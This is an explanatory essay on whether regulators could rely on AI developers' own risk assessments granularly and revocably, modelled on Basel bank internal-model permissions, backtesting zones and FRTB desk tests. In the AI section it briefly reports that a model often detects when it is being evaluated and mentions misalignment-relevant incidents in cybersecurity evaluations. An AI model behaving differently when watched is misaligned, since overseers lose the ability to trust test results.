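# Granular and revocable regulatory reliance on AI developers' risk assessments

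## What does it mean for a regulator to rely on a developer's own risk assessment?

Regulators usually set a firm's duties themselves, but in a few industries the firm's own estimate of its risks determines how heavy those duties are. Banking is a well-developed example. Since the 1990s, a large bank has been able to ask its supervisor for permission to use its own statistical models to calculate how much capital it needs against trading losses. The supervisor can refuse, or it can grant permission and later withdraw it, either for the whole bank or for a single group of traders.

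Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also estimate their own risks. Before Anthropic or OpenAI releases a model, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and judge whether the company's protections are good enough, a judgement called the developer's self-assessment. Could a regulator rely on it the way bank supervisors rely on a bank's statistics, accepting one part at a time and keeping the ability to withdraw that acceptance? Banking has detailed rules for this kind of reliance, but how it would work for AI is still mostly a design question.

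### Why banks may measure their own risk

Suppose a bank owns assets worth $100 million and owes $92 million to depositors and other lenders. The remaining $8 million belongs to its shareholders and is the bank's capital. If the assets lose $5 million, the shareholders take the loss and the bank can still repay everyone else, but it can't if the assets lose $10 million. Regulators therefore require a minimum amount of capital, which is higher for banks with riskier assets. Banks would generally like to hold less, because less capital means a higher return on each shareholder's dollar in a good year.

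A bank can calculate how much capital it needs to hold against its trades in two ways. Under the standardised approach, it enters its positions into the regulator's own formula, which applies fixed weights to each kind of asset, so every bank with the same positions gets the same answer. Alternatively, it can use an internal model, a statistical model that the bank builds itself and the supervisor approves.

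The classic output of an internal model is value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a set period. A one-day value-at-risk of $10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. It doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on those days. International rules now base the capital requirement on expected shortfall, the average loss across the bad days, but still use value-at-risk to compare past forecasts with actual results.

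Banks should be allowed to do this because they know more about their own risks. A bank sees its positions minute by minute and employs people who understand them. A formula that has to fit every bank will be crude. It may require capital for two trades separately when they nearly cancel each other out, and it may require too little for an exotic risk its drafters never considered, which gives banks a reason to take on more of that risk.

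But the bank that knows more about its risks also gains from underestimating them. If required capital is proportional to the model's risk estimate, an estimate that is 30% too low cuts the requirement by 30%. This can happen without anyone lying, because building a model involves dozens of defensible choices, such as how many years of price history to use and how to treat an asset that rarely trades. Staff only need to favor a lower estimate in most of them.

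So supervisors attach conditions. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that countries then put into their own law. Under its *Internal models approach*, a bank needs its supervisor's explicit approval to use its own risk model. The supervisor must first satisfy itself that the bank has sound risk management, enough skilled staff and a model with a track record of reasonable accuracy. People outside the team that built the model must validate it at least once a year, and the bank needs fresh approval before any significant change. The model must also share its core design with the one the bank uses to manage its own trading, which makes it harder for the bank to show the regulator a model that understates risk while using a more realistic one itself. Each trading desk (a defined group of traders and positions with its own strategy) must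 also pass regular statistical tests, and a desk without approval uses the standardised approach.

An approval of this sort is what "permission" means: a regulator's agreement that a firm's self-assessment may determine which obligations apply to it.

### What a developer's self-assessment contains

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 along with a system card, a document in which a developer reports how it tested a model and what it concluded.

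The assessment starts from a safety framework, the developer's written policy on severe risks. Anthropic has two. Its Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to testing models against thresholds for catastrophic risk. Its Frontier Compliance Framework describes how the company meets legal requirements in places such as California and the European Union, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

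The framework defines capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would become dangerous in a particular way. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is currently the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic's reason for the CB-2 finding is that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below that threshold.

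The assessment therefore depends heavily on the evaluations of Mythos 5.1, which involve a lot of judgement. On two long automated virology tasks, Anthropic counted a score above 0.80 as notable, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Experts in biological and chemical defence also tried to get dangerous help from the model and rated its answers from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the information saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0.

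In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Some specialised in plant disease and some did not. The graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from the specialists, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that a model may be able to stand in for scarce expertise, though defending a crop is different from designing a weapon, the specialists caught technical problems that the model had missed, and five teams is a tiny sample. Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, citing weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that only an expert would notice. That conclusion seems reasonable, but a different group of careful people could easily have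 decided otherwise.

Anthropic makes separate findings for other risks. For Opus 5.5, it found no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of its own research. It also found a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend).

The next part of a self-assessment covers the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1, even though it had judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2. Most cybersecurity tasks go to an older model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), and biologists whose work the safeguards obstruct can apply for verified access. The last part is the release decision. Anthropic decided to release Opus 5.5 on its own platforms and through three large cloud providers.

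The developer does most of the risk assessment itself. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) records that outsiders tested that model before release, including METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. But Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 evaluations in-house, and in each case it wrote the thresholds, weighed the results and made the decision. It can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (2026), a periodic review of all its models, includes updated thresholds for novel chemical and biological weapons and for the automation of AI research. There may be good reasons for each update, but a bank would have needed its supervisor's approval before making a change of that size to its internal model.

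The developer is in the same position as the bank. It knows far more about its model than any regulator does, and it earns money sooner if the answer is reassuring. A regulator therefore needs a reason beyond the developer's word to believe the answers. None of this shows that Anthropic's answers understate the risk, and its extra biological safeguards are some evidence of caution.

### Ignoring, reading and relying

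A regulator can respond to a document like the Opus 5.5 card in one of three ways. Suppose a law required every developer of a very large AI model to wait sixty days before release while government scientists tested whether the model could help with novel biological weapons.

If the regulator ignores the self-assessment, Opus 5.5 is subject to a sixty-day wait because it is large, whatever Anthropic found on CB-2. This is the counterpart of the standardised approach. A developer's optimism can do no damage, because the wait doesn't depend on the developer's assessment. But the rule is blunt, since a large model with no biological capability is held as long as a dangerous one, and a small dangerous model isn't held at all.

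If the regulator reads the self-assessment, Opus 5.5 still waits sixty days, but the government's scientists have the card when they start work. They can see which tests Anthropic ran, ask about the chemist who gave a 0, and compare the card with those of other companies. Much current writing on AI oversight is written with this use in mind. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) offers guidance on reports about models that companies use internally for weeks or months before any public release. It is meant first for developers' safety teams, and then for regulators and auditors who want to know what good reporting looks like.

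If the regulator lets the self-assessment determine obligations, Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 lifts the sixty-day wait. Only this use of a self-assessment is reliance in the full sense and requires a permission. Anthropic now gains two months of sales from the finding, and the regulator has to care about the quality of the evidence, because a bad assessment directly results in a model on the market with too few precautions.

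In practice, it can be hard to tell reading a report from relying on it. A regulator with wide discretion may read a reassuring report and quietly leave the company alone. The report has then determined how the company is treated, though nobody agreed that it should. A law that only required developers to follow their own frameworks would have much the same effect. Anthropic's findings already help determine which safeguards it applies, but this happens under its own policy and involves no permission from a regulator. The advantage of an explicit permission is that someone has to grant it, on stated conditions, and can be asked why.

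### What "granular" and "revocable" add

The simplest form of reliance would be all-or-nothing. A regulator would decide that a developer's assessments are trustworthy, and from then on the developer's findings would determine its own duties in every area.

A company's evidence is rarely equally strong for every risk, so a regulator that can only accept or reject the whole assessment must either accept the weak findings along with the strong or discard both. Anthropic supported its biological finding on Mythos 5.1 with expert panels, scoring rubrics and human exercises. On influence operations, the model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its harmful manipulation thresholds, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and used simulated people as targets. On misalignment, Anthropic reported signs that Opus 5.5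 often detects when it is being evaluated, according to Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). This makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict from its behaviour in tests.

A granular permission covers a unit smaller than the whole firm. In the Basel rules on trading risk, the unit of permission is the trading desk. For AI, it could be a single model, a risk domain (a class of harm that a developer assesses separately, such as cyberattack or biological weapons) or an assessment method such as expert red-teaming. With permissions by risk domain, a regulator could rely on Anthropic's biological findings but not on its misalignment findings. The default obligations, which the regulator itself sets, would then apply to misalignment.

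All-or-nothing trust also becomes outdated. Three weeks separated Fable 5.1 from Opus 5.5, and methods that suited one generation of models may not suit the next. Anthropic plans to drop one of its biology tests because it increasingly doubts that the results track anything in the real world. In the same card, it raised its rating of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" after the disclosure of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A regulator that had granted permanent permission based on the earlier evidence could not revise it in response to these changes.

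A revocable permission lasts only as long as the firm keeps meeting the conditions. Certain failures are defined in advance as triggers that narrow, suspend or end it. The firm then returns to the default obligations, and its own risk assessment no longer determines its duties. It can stay in business, just as a bank's traders can keep trading under the standardised approach.

Granting permission in small units also makes it easier to revoke. If a supervisor's only sanction is to withdraw everything, it will hesitate to use it. A bank that lost permission for all its trading at once might need a lot of new capital quickly, quite possibly in a falling market. The bank knows this too, and may conclude that the supervisor won't act. Withdrawing permission from one trading desk is much less disruptive. This is an argument about incentives, not evidence that supervisors behave this way.

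Granularity also has drawbacks. A regulator has more units to monitor, and assessing each one separately can miss dangers that involve more than one. For example, a model that is both skilled at hacking and inclined to ignore its instructions may be more dangerous than separate assessments of cyberattack and misalignment would suggest.

### Has anyone proposed this for AI?

Apparently no one has proposed granular and revocable reliance on AI developers' risk assessments, though this is hard to establish in a literature so young and scattered. The nearest published proposal, Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), maps six mechanisms from Basel III, the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, onto AI systems that developers use internally. It would track three measures, including hours spent on red-teaming, so that faster growth in capability automatically triggers stronger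 safeguards, much as riskier assets oblige a bank to hold more capital. Mehta's summary of the plan does not include a regulator permitting a developer's own judgement to set its duties, or being able to grant that permission for cyberattack and withdraw it for biology. *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, also recommends learning from finance, but its advice is about how companies organise themselves, by giving each type of risk a named owner and having the owners meet regularly.

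The analogy with banking is weak in three places. Bank supervisors approve a kind of model that the profession has used for decades, whereas *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the voluntary commitments companies made at the Seoul summit all call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined. A supervisor can also raise a bank's capital requirement by a tenth, but a developer's obligations are a list of things to do, which is harder to adjust by degrees. Finally, a bank's shareholders are the first to lose money when its model is wrong. If someone uses an AI system to build a biological weapon, as AI Frontiers observes, the harm falls on society at large, so the developer has less incentive to assess the risk accurately.

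## How does a trading desk gain and lose the right to use its bank's model?

A trading desk can use its bank's internal model once the supervisor has approved both the bank and the desk. It then has to keep passing two statistical tests, which the bank runs every quarter. If the desk fails, only that desk loses the right to use the model.

Older rules had banks run their models across the whole firm, and US rules still do, according to *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher on proposed changes to the US rules. The desk-by-desk system comes from the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), the Basel Committee's rewrite of its trading-risk standards after the 2008 crisis, when banks turned out to have too little capital to cover their trading losses.

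### Approving the bank, then the desk

Under the Basel Committee's standard, the supervisor starts with the bank, looking at how it has organised its desks and whether the model meets the general conditions on staff, validation and track record. The bank also needs a risk control unit that is independent of the traders, reports directly to senior management and analyses the model's output every day. It must have an independent review at least once a year that is detailed enough to show which desks a fault affects. Without that detail, a supervisor who learned of a fault would have to act against every desk or none.

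The bank then nominates the desks it wants permission for, subject to rules against cherry-picking. There are also rules about what counts as a desk. In the US proposal, for example, a desk needs its own business strategy, common risk limits and a single set of books, all under a policy that senior management has approved. This should make it harder for a bank to move positions between desks to pass a test.

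Finally, the supervisor decides whether to approve each desk. The bank must supply a year of results from both tests, and the supervisor can require a period of live testing before the model affects capital. A desk that could lose money when a company or government defaults also needs approval for a separate model of default risk, and can apply for it only once the main model has passed. Even on an approved desk, risks with too few observable prices stay outside the main model and have a separate capital charge.

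### Counting the bad days

The simpler test is backtesting. Every day, the bank compares the desk's result with the model's value-at-risk forecast at two confidence levels, 99% and 97.5%. A day on which the loss exceeds the forecast is an exception. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or 30 at the 97.5% level in 12 months, the Basel Committee's rules require the bank to use the standardised approach for all the desk's positions.

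A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions at the 99% level and about six at the 97.5% level. The limits are nearly five times as high. If exceptions were independent of one another, an accurate model would have about a two-in-a-million chance of breaking the 99% limit in a given year. Real losses cluster in crises, so some leniency makes sense, but it also allows poor models to pass. Again assuming independence, a model whose 99% forecast was exceeded on 3% of days, three times as often as it should be, would break the limit in only about one year in 25.

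The bank counts a desk's exceptions twice, once using actual profit and once using a hypothetical profit that leaves out trading during the day, and the higher count applies. A day on which the bank can't produce the figures also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing data. If a crisis makes many banks' models fail their tests at once, supervisors may let desks keep their permission while the banks update their models, though the Committee reserves this for the most extraordinary circumstances. The bank also backtests the model across its approved desks together, and a poor result raises the capital charge for all of them.

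### Comparing two versions of the same day's profit

A model can pass backtesting simply because the year was quiet. The profit-and-loss attribution test checks whether the model includes the factors that move the desk's profits.

Banks usually value the same position in two systems. Traders rely on a detailed front-office system, which also produces the bank's reported profits. The risk model has to revalue the whole portfolio under a large number of possible market moves, so it takes shortcuts. For the attribution test, the bank calculates one profit figure from each system every day:

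- The **hypothetical profit** comes from the front-office system. It is the change in value of the positions the desk held at the previous day's close, at today's prices, ignoring new trades, fees and commissions.
- The **risk-theoretical profit** comes from the risk model's own pricing of the same day, and reflects only the prices and rates that the model includes.

Suppose a desk holds bonds from twenty car makers, and the risk model prices them all using the industry's average interest rate. One company announces a large recall and its bonds fall by 10%. The hypothetical profit includes the loss, but the risk-theoretical profit barely changes because the industry average barely moved. If this happens often, the model is missing a risk that matters to the desk.

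The bank compares the two series over the latest 250 trading days, using two statistics. The first is the Spearman correlation. The bank ranks the days in each series from worst to best, and the correlation measures how closely the rankings match. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance compares the distribution of profits and losses in the two series without matching them day by day. For each profit level, such as a loss of $1 million, the bank calculates the share of days at or below it in each series. The distance is the largest gap between the two shares at any level. If the hypothetical series has 50 days with losses of at least $1 million and the risk-theoretical series has only 20, the gap at that level is 30 days out of 250, or 0.12.

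The two statistics together place the desk in a zone:

| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | desk uses the model |
| Amber | any combination that is neither green nor red | | desk uses the model, bank pays a surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | desk moves to the standardised approach |

Each statistic detects a fault that the other misses. If the risk model halved every day's profit or loss, the rankings would match and the Spearman correlation would be 1. But the spread would be too narrow, and for normally distributed profits the distance would be about 0.16, which is in the red zone. A model that produced the right spread of profits on the wrong days would pass on distance and fail on correlation.

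The correlation is a poor guide to model quality for desks that hedge well. Suppose the risk model's pricing errors are random and typically about $0.5 million a day. On a desk whose profits typically swing by $10 million a day, the errors barely lower the correlation, which stays above 0.99. Another desk has hedged away nearly all its market risk, so its profits swing by only $0.5 million. The same errors now give a correlation of about 0.69, which puts the desk in the red zone even though it is much safer than the first. *Regulators should be careful what they wish for on FRTB*, an opinion piece in the trade publication Risk.net, also argues that whether a desk passes depends less on the quality of its model than on its trading strategy.

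### What amber and red cost

An amber desk keeps its permission, but the bank gives back part of the capital it saves by using the model. The Basel Committee's formula covers all the green and amber desks together:

surcharge = k × (standardised charge − modelled charge), with a minimum of zero

k = 0.5 × (standardised charges of the amber desks ÷ standardised charges of the green and amber desks)

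For example, a bank might have three desks, with standardised charges of 100 for a green desk, 60 for an amber desk and 40 for a red desk. If these charges are simply added together, the green and amber desks need 160 under the standardised approach. The model gives 110 for the two, a saving of 50.

Then k is 0.5 × 60/160, or 0.1875, and the surcharge is 0.1875 × 50, or about 9.4. The red desk can't use the model, so the bank adds that desk's full standardised charge of 40. The total is 110 + 9.4 + 40, or about 159.4.

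If the amber desk turns red, the surcharge disappears because no amber desk remains, but the desk's own charge rises to the standardised 60. The model now covers only the green desk, so the bank has to run it again for that desk alone. The bank can't simply divide the old figure of 110 between the desks, since losses on one may partly offset gains on the other. If the model gives 70 for the green desk, the total is 70 + 60 + 40 = 170.

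| Middle desk's zone | Modelled charge | Surcharge | Standardised charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 110 | 0 | 40 | 150 |
| Amber | 110 | 9.4 | 40 | 159.4 |
| Red | 70 | 0 | 100 | 170 |

The amber surcharge is therefore roughly a halfway step. The amber desk accounts for 37.5% of the standardised charges of the desks using the model, so its proportional share of the saving is 18.75, and the surcharge is half of that. If every desk using the model were amber, the bank would lose half its total saving. Desk-level backtesting has no intermediate step, so a desk keeps the model with 12 exceptions at the 99% level and loses it with 13.

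The standard also partially caps the total. The limit is what the bank would need if all its desks used the standardised approach, which is 200 here, plus any amount by which the model's charge for the desks it covers exceeds the standardised charge for those desks. The cap makes no difference in this example.

### Getting the permission back

A red desk can use the model again only after it reaches the green zone on the attribution test, not just amber, and meets the backtesting limits over the past 12 months. An amber desk has to meet the same two conditions before the bank can treat it as green again.

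The 12-month window can keep a desk excluded for a long time. If a desk has 13 exceptions at the 99% level in one bad month, those days stay in the count for a year, even if the bank repairs the model. But the conditions for return are as definite as those for removal, so a bank knows what it has to do.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Canada and Japan have already introduced the new framework. The EU, the UK and the US are introducing it later, and all three have moved to ensure that no desk loses its permission because of the attribution test during the first three years.

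In the EU, the framework applies from 1 January 2027. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026), adopted in June, lets banks keep using their models until the end of 2029 on desks that fail the attribution test, which they calculate only for monitoring. The Commission says that several desks had struggled to pass even where the model was not necessarily at fault, and that other countries were suspending the test, which would have left EU banks at a disadvantage. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had three months to object and could ask for three more, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026). The EU's banking authority, the EBA (2026), noted that they were still scrutinising the act in August.

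The UK's rules are final, but its new regime for internal models starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the package. Those rules already included a one-year period in which a desk that failed the attribution test would not automatically lose the right to use its bank's model. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the UK's bank supervisor, proposed extending that period to three years in *CP9/26* (2026), a consultation that closed on 18 September. It said it needed more evidence on where to set the thresholds, and that banks had raised particular concerns about the Spearman correlation. It would keep collecting test results and could still intervene if it had significant concerns about a desk's model.

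US agencies proposed their version on 19 March 2026. A desk that failed backtesting would lose the model immediately after the quarterly review, but even a red result on the attribution test would have no automatic consequence for three years. After that, an amber result would bring a surcharge and a red one would move the desk to the standardised approach. The desk would have to pass both tests to use the model again.

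If the EU act and the UK and US proposals take effect unchanged, backtesting will be the only one of the two tests that can automatically end a desk's use of the model during those years, and a fairly poor model can stay within its limits. The regulators had a reasonable case for waiting, since a test that fails well-hedged desks penalises banks for reducing risk. But the delay means that the other test, which is the most distinctive part of the desk-level system, will have little direct effect at first.

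### Why so few banks want permission

ISDA's *Fundamental Review of the Trading Book* (2024), a study by the derivatives industry's trade association, found that many banks with approved models planned to move entirely to the standardised approach. Banks keeping models planned to use them for only 15–40% of their trading books, compared with an average of 85% under the previous rules. Risk.net's *Study finds just 10 banks plan to apply for FRTB models*, which covers research by ISDA and the consultancy EY, reported that at least 10 banks worldwide intended to apply for permission under the new framework. Bank of Montreal and UBS, which were already subject to the framework, chose the standardised approach (Wood, 2026, *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*).

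ISDA represents banks that want easier rules, so it has an interest in showing that the current ones discourage banks. But the PRA reached a similar view after looking at the applications it had received, and wrote that "a surprisingly small number of firms" had been planning to use models.

This seems odd, because the standardised approach typically requires more capital, as the Bank of England notes. ISDA's *US Basel III Endgame* (2026) estimates that the US proposal would raise banks' risk-weighted assets for trading, the figure on which regulators base required capital, by about 89% if every desk used the standardised approach. With the models that supervisors currently approve, the increase would be about 30%. On those figures, banks would need about 45% more capital for trading if they gave up models entirely than if they kept them. This is again an industry estimate, and it assumes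 that banks would keep their present approvals.

Part of the explanation is that a bank bears the costs of using a model whether or not it gets the savings. It has to build, validate and document the model, run the tests, and still calculate the standardised charge in case a desk loses permission. It could lose the saving on any desk at the next quarterly review. Even when a desk keeps its permission, other rules reduce the saving, including extra charges for risks with too few observable prices and an overall limit on how far models can lower a bank's capital requirement.

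Granting permission desk by desk can also prevent a bank from offsetting risks between desks. Suppose one desk owns shares and another has sold similar shares short. Under the standardised approach, much of the risk cancels out. If only one of them moves to the model, the bank calculates two separate charges and adds them together, which removes the offset. The PRA found that a bank's total requirement could therefore rise when it moved its first few desks to the model, even if those desks' own charges fell and despite the partial cap. It proposed changing the calculation so that the bank keeps the benefit of those offsets. A regulator that grants permission in small parts needs some method like this for combining the results, or the first permissions may not be worth having.

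Low take-up can also discourage further take-up. The European Commission observed that, because so few banks worldwide had adopted the new models, outside data vendors had done little to develop the price data that would make the models cheaper to use. Another part of its June act may weaken the incentive further. Banks whose requirements rise under the new framework can temporarily reduce them towards the previous level, so they have less reason to pay for a model.

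So far, relaxing the rules has had limited effect. In October, *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that the EU's temporary relief had done little to encourage use of the internal models approach (IMA). The Commission had by then announced plans for permanent changes, according to *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB* (Wilkes, 2026). The US version may attract more banks, since its many small differences add up to a stronger incentive, according to specialists interviewed for *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026). But in November, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that risk managers expected US-inspired reforms to bring only a small increase in model use, on a limited number of desks.

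Some of this decline was deliberate. The Basel Committee said in 2012 that it wanted banks to rely less on models, because some had underestimated risk in the crisis. The Risk.net opinion piece argues that the decline may have gone further than regulators expected, and that the outcome now depends on how good the standardised approach is. That approach bases its assumptions on price movements in 2008. By early 2022, nine of 32 large European and North American banks were using the Covid-19 period, rather than 2008, as the worst stretch for their own portfolios.

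## How are banks penalised before a model is disallowed?

The backtest of a bank's whole model penalises the bank gradually, unlike desk-level backtesting, which has no intermediate step. The bank has to hold more capital as exceptions accumulate, and the supervisor stops it from using the model only in the most serious cases. The Basel Committee introduced this scale in 1996, long before it introduced desk-level tests, and has changed it little since.

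### The three zones

Every quarter, the bank counts its exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, using value-at-risk at 99% confidence. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorted the counts into three zones: green for up to four exceptions, amber (then called yellow) for five to nine, and red for ten or more. The attribution test for desks uses the same colours for a separate set of zones.

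A bank must hold capital equal to the loss its model estimates times a multiplier, which leaves a margin for losses the model may not capture. Regulators penalise the bank by raising the multiplier. In 1996, it started at 3 and could rise to 4. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains the current version, in which it starts at 1.5 and can rise to 2.

| Exceptions | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 | Multiplier, current | Penalty, 1996 | Penalty, current |
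|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | none | none |
| 5 | Amber | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 6 | Amber | 3.50 | 1.76 | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| 7 | Amber | 3.65 | 1.83 | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 8 | Amber | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25.0% | 25.3% |
| 9 | Amber | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28.3% | 28.0% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The starting multiplier has halved, while the proportional penalty has barely changed. The multiplier now applies to expected shortfall instead of value-at-risk, so the halving alone doesn't mean that banks hold less capital.

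The Committee chose the steps so that the penalty would roughly correct the model's estimate. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the model covers only 98% of days, when it should cover 99%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, a loss estimate that covers 99% of days is about 1.14 times as large as one that covers 98%. Multiplying 3 by 1.14 gives about 3.4, which is the multiplier for five exceptions.

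Real trading losses have fat tails, meaning extreme days are more common than a normal distribution predicts. The Committee wrote that this concern influenced the steps, but the same normal calculation gives an increase of about 33% for ten exceptions and comes within roughly a percentage point of all the other steps in the 1996 scale. The scale therefore adds little for fat tails.

### Why the Committee rejected a single cut-off

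The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of any number of exceptions if each day is independent of the others. If a model's forecast fails on a share p of days, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is:

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. For an accurate model, p is 0.01. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250, or 8.1%. The chances of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5%, 25.7%, 21.5% and 13.4%. These five chances add up to 89.2%, so an accurate model has five or more exceptions in 10.8% of years.

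The Committee started the amber zone at the first count where an accurate model would have that many exceptions or fewer at least 95% of the time. That count is five. It started the red zone where the same probability reaches 99.99%, which is at ten. The Basel Committee also publishes the probabilities for inaccurate models, which show how often each kind of model lands in each zone:

| Days the model really covers | Exceptions expected | Green | Amber | Red |
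|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

Suppose the Committee had disallowed models at a single number of exceptions. With a cut-off of five, about one in nine accurate models would fail each year. With a cut-off of ten, an accurate model would fail about once in 4,000 years, but a model that covers only 97% of days would pass 77.9% of the time. A cut-off of seven would fail 1.4% of accurate models and pass 37.5% of those with 97% coverage.

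Small differences in a model's coverage can lead to quite different amounts of capital. Under a normal distribution, a loss estimate that covers 97% of days is about a fifth smaller than one that covers 99%, so a test that usually misses the difference would let a bank cut its trading capital by about that much.

The Committee rejected a single threshold because no cut-off both spares accurate models and catches most of the inaccurate ones. It matched the size of the penalty to the strength of the evidence. Five exceptions are weak evidence of a bad model, so a supervisor who acts on them will often be wrong. But a mistaken penalty at that level raises the bank's capital requirement by about 13%, and the bank can keep using the model.

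If the supervisor always applies the penalties in the table, days are independent and losses are normally distributed, the scale removes most of the capital saving from underestimating risk. A bank with an accurate model incurs an average penalty of about 1.7%, purely through bad luck. A bank whose model covers 97% of days incurs about 21% on average, which leaves it with only about 4% less capital than the first bank. The scale works less well for worse models because the penalty is capped at a third. At 95% coverage, the bank would still hold about 9% less capital than it should, so the supervisor also needs the power to disallow the model.

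### Who has to prove that the model is sound

In 1996, the Basel Committee wanted supervisors to presume that an amber result called for a higher multiplier unless the bank could show that its model was fundamentally sound. It allowed this exception because it had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck". It put the burden of proof on the bank because supervisors would otherwise have to prove that a complicated model was faulty while arguing with the people who built it.

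The bank had to document and explain every exception, whether the cause was a broken system, a crude model or bad luck. The Committee also suggested that banks present separate backtests for different trading units, which could reveal the source of a fault. Many banks already ran such tests, an early use of the information that later made desk-by-desk permission possible.

In the red zone, the Committee wanted the supervisor to raise the multiplier from 3 to 4 automatically, because an accurate model would almost never produce ten independent exceptions. The supervisor would also investigate and require the bank to start improving the model immediately. The Committee accepted that a rule with these penalties was imperfect, but preferred it to relying entirely on supervisors' judgement or having no incentives at all.

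The current standard is worded more strictly. A version that took effect in December 2019 still contained the passage on the burden of proof, but the Basel Committee has since dropped it and now states that the supervisor "will impose" a higher requirement in the amber zone. Its guidance still tells supervisors to encourage the bank to present more information before they act, so it is unclear how far a bank can contest the higher requirement. In the red zone, the supervisor automatically raises the multiplier or may disallow the model. It can also consider disallowing a model in the amber zone if the problems are severe enough.

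The standard lets a bank leave out one kind of exception unless the supervisor objects. The loss must have come from a risk with too few observable prices, and the separate capital charge for that risk must have been larger than the entire loss that day. This seems sensible, because the bank already held enough capital to cover the loss.

The 1996 framework contained a broader escape clause. In a major regime shift, when prices suddenly become more volatile or move together in new ways, even an accurate model could have many exceptions, all for the same reason. A supervisor could then simply require the bank to update its model as quickly as possible. The Committee meant this to be extremely rare, and restated its commitment to automatic penalties in the red zone. The current standard keeps the clause as the crisis relief for trading desks.

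### What supervisors did in March 2020

The Covid-19 market crash severely tested the scale. In a Federal Reserve note, *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) studied nine of the largest US banks and 16 others. The nine large banks had 57 exceptions in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. An accurate model would normally have fewer than one per quarter.

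Banks' capital requirements were already rising because volatile markets increased their value-at-risk, and the multiplier then risked raising them further. ISDA (2020) estimated that risk-weighted assets for trading rose 22% in the first quarter, partly because of backtesting exceptions. Such a penalty can make a crisis worse, since a bank that suddenly needs more capital may sell assets into a falling market.

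In March and April, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), let certain banks keep their multipliers from the end of 2019, according to RegReport's *OCC bulletin provides Q&A on COVID impacts on market volatility* (2020). The OCC explained that regulators might need more time to find the causes of the exceptions. US regulators later excluded every exception between 6 and 27 March. Abboud and colleagues calculated that the relief prevented a $3.3 billion increase in capital requirements.

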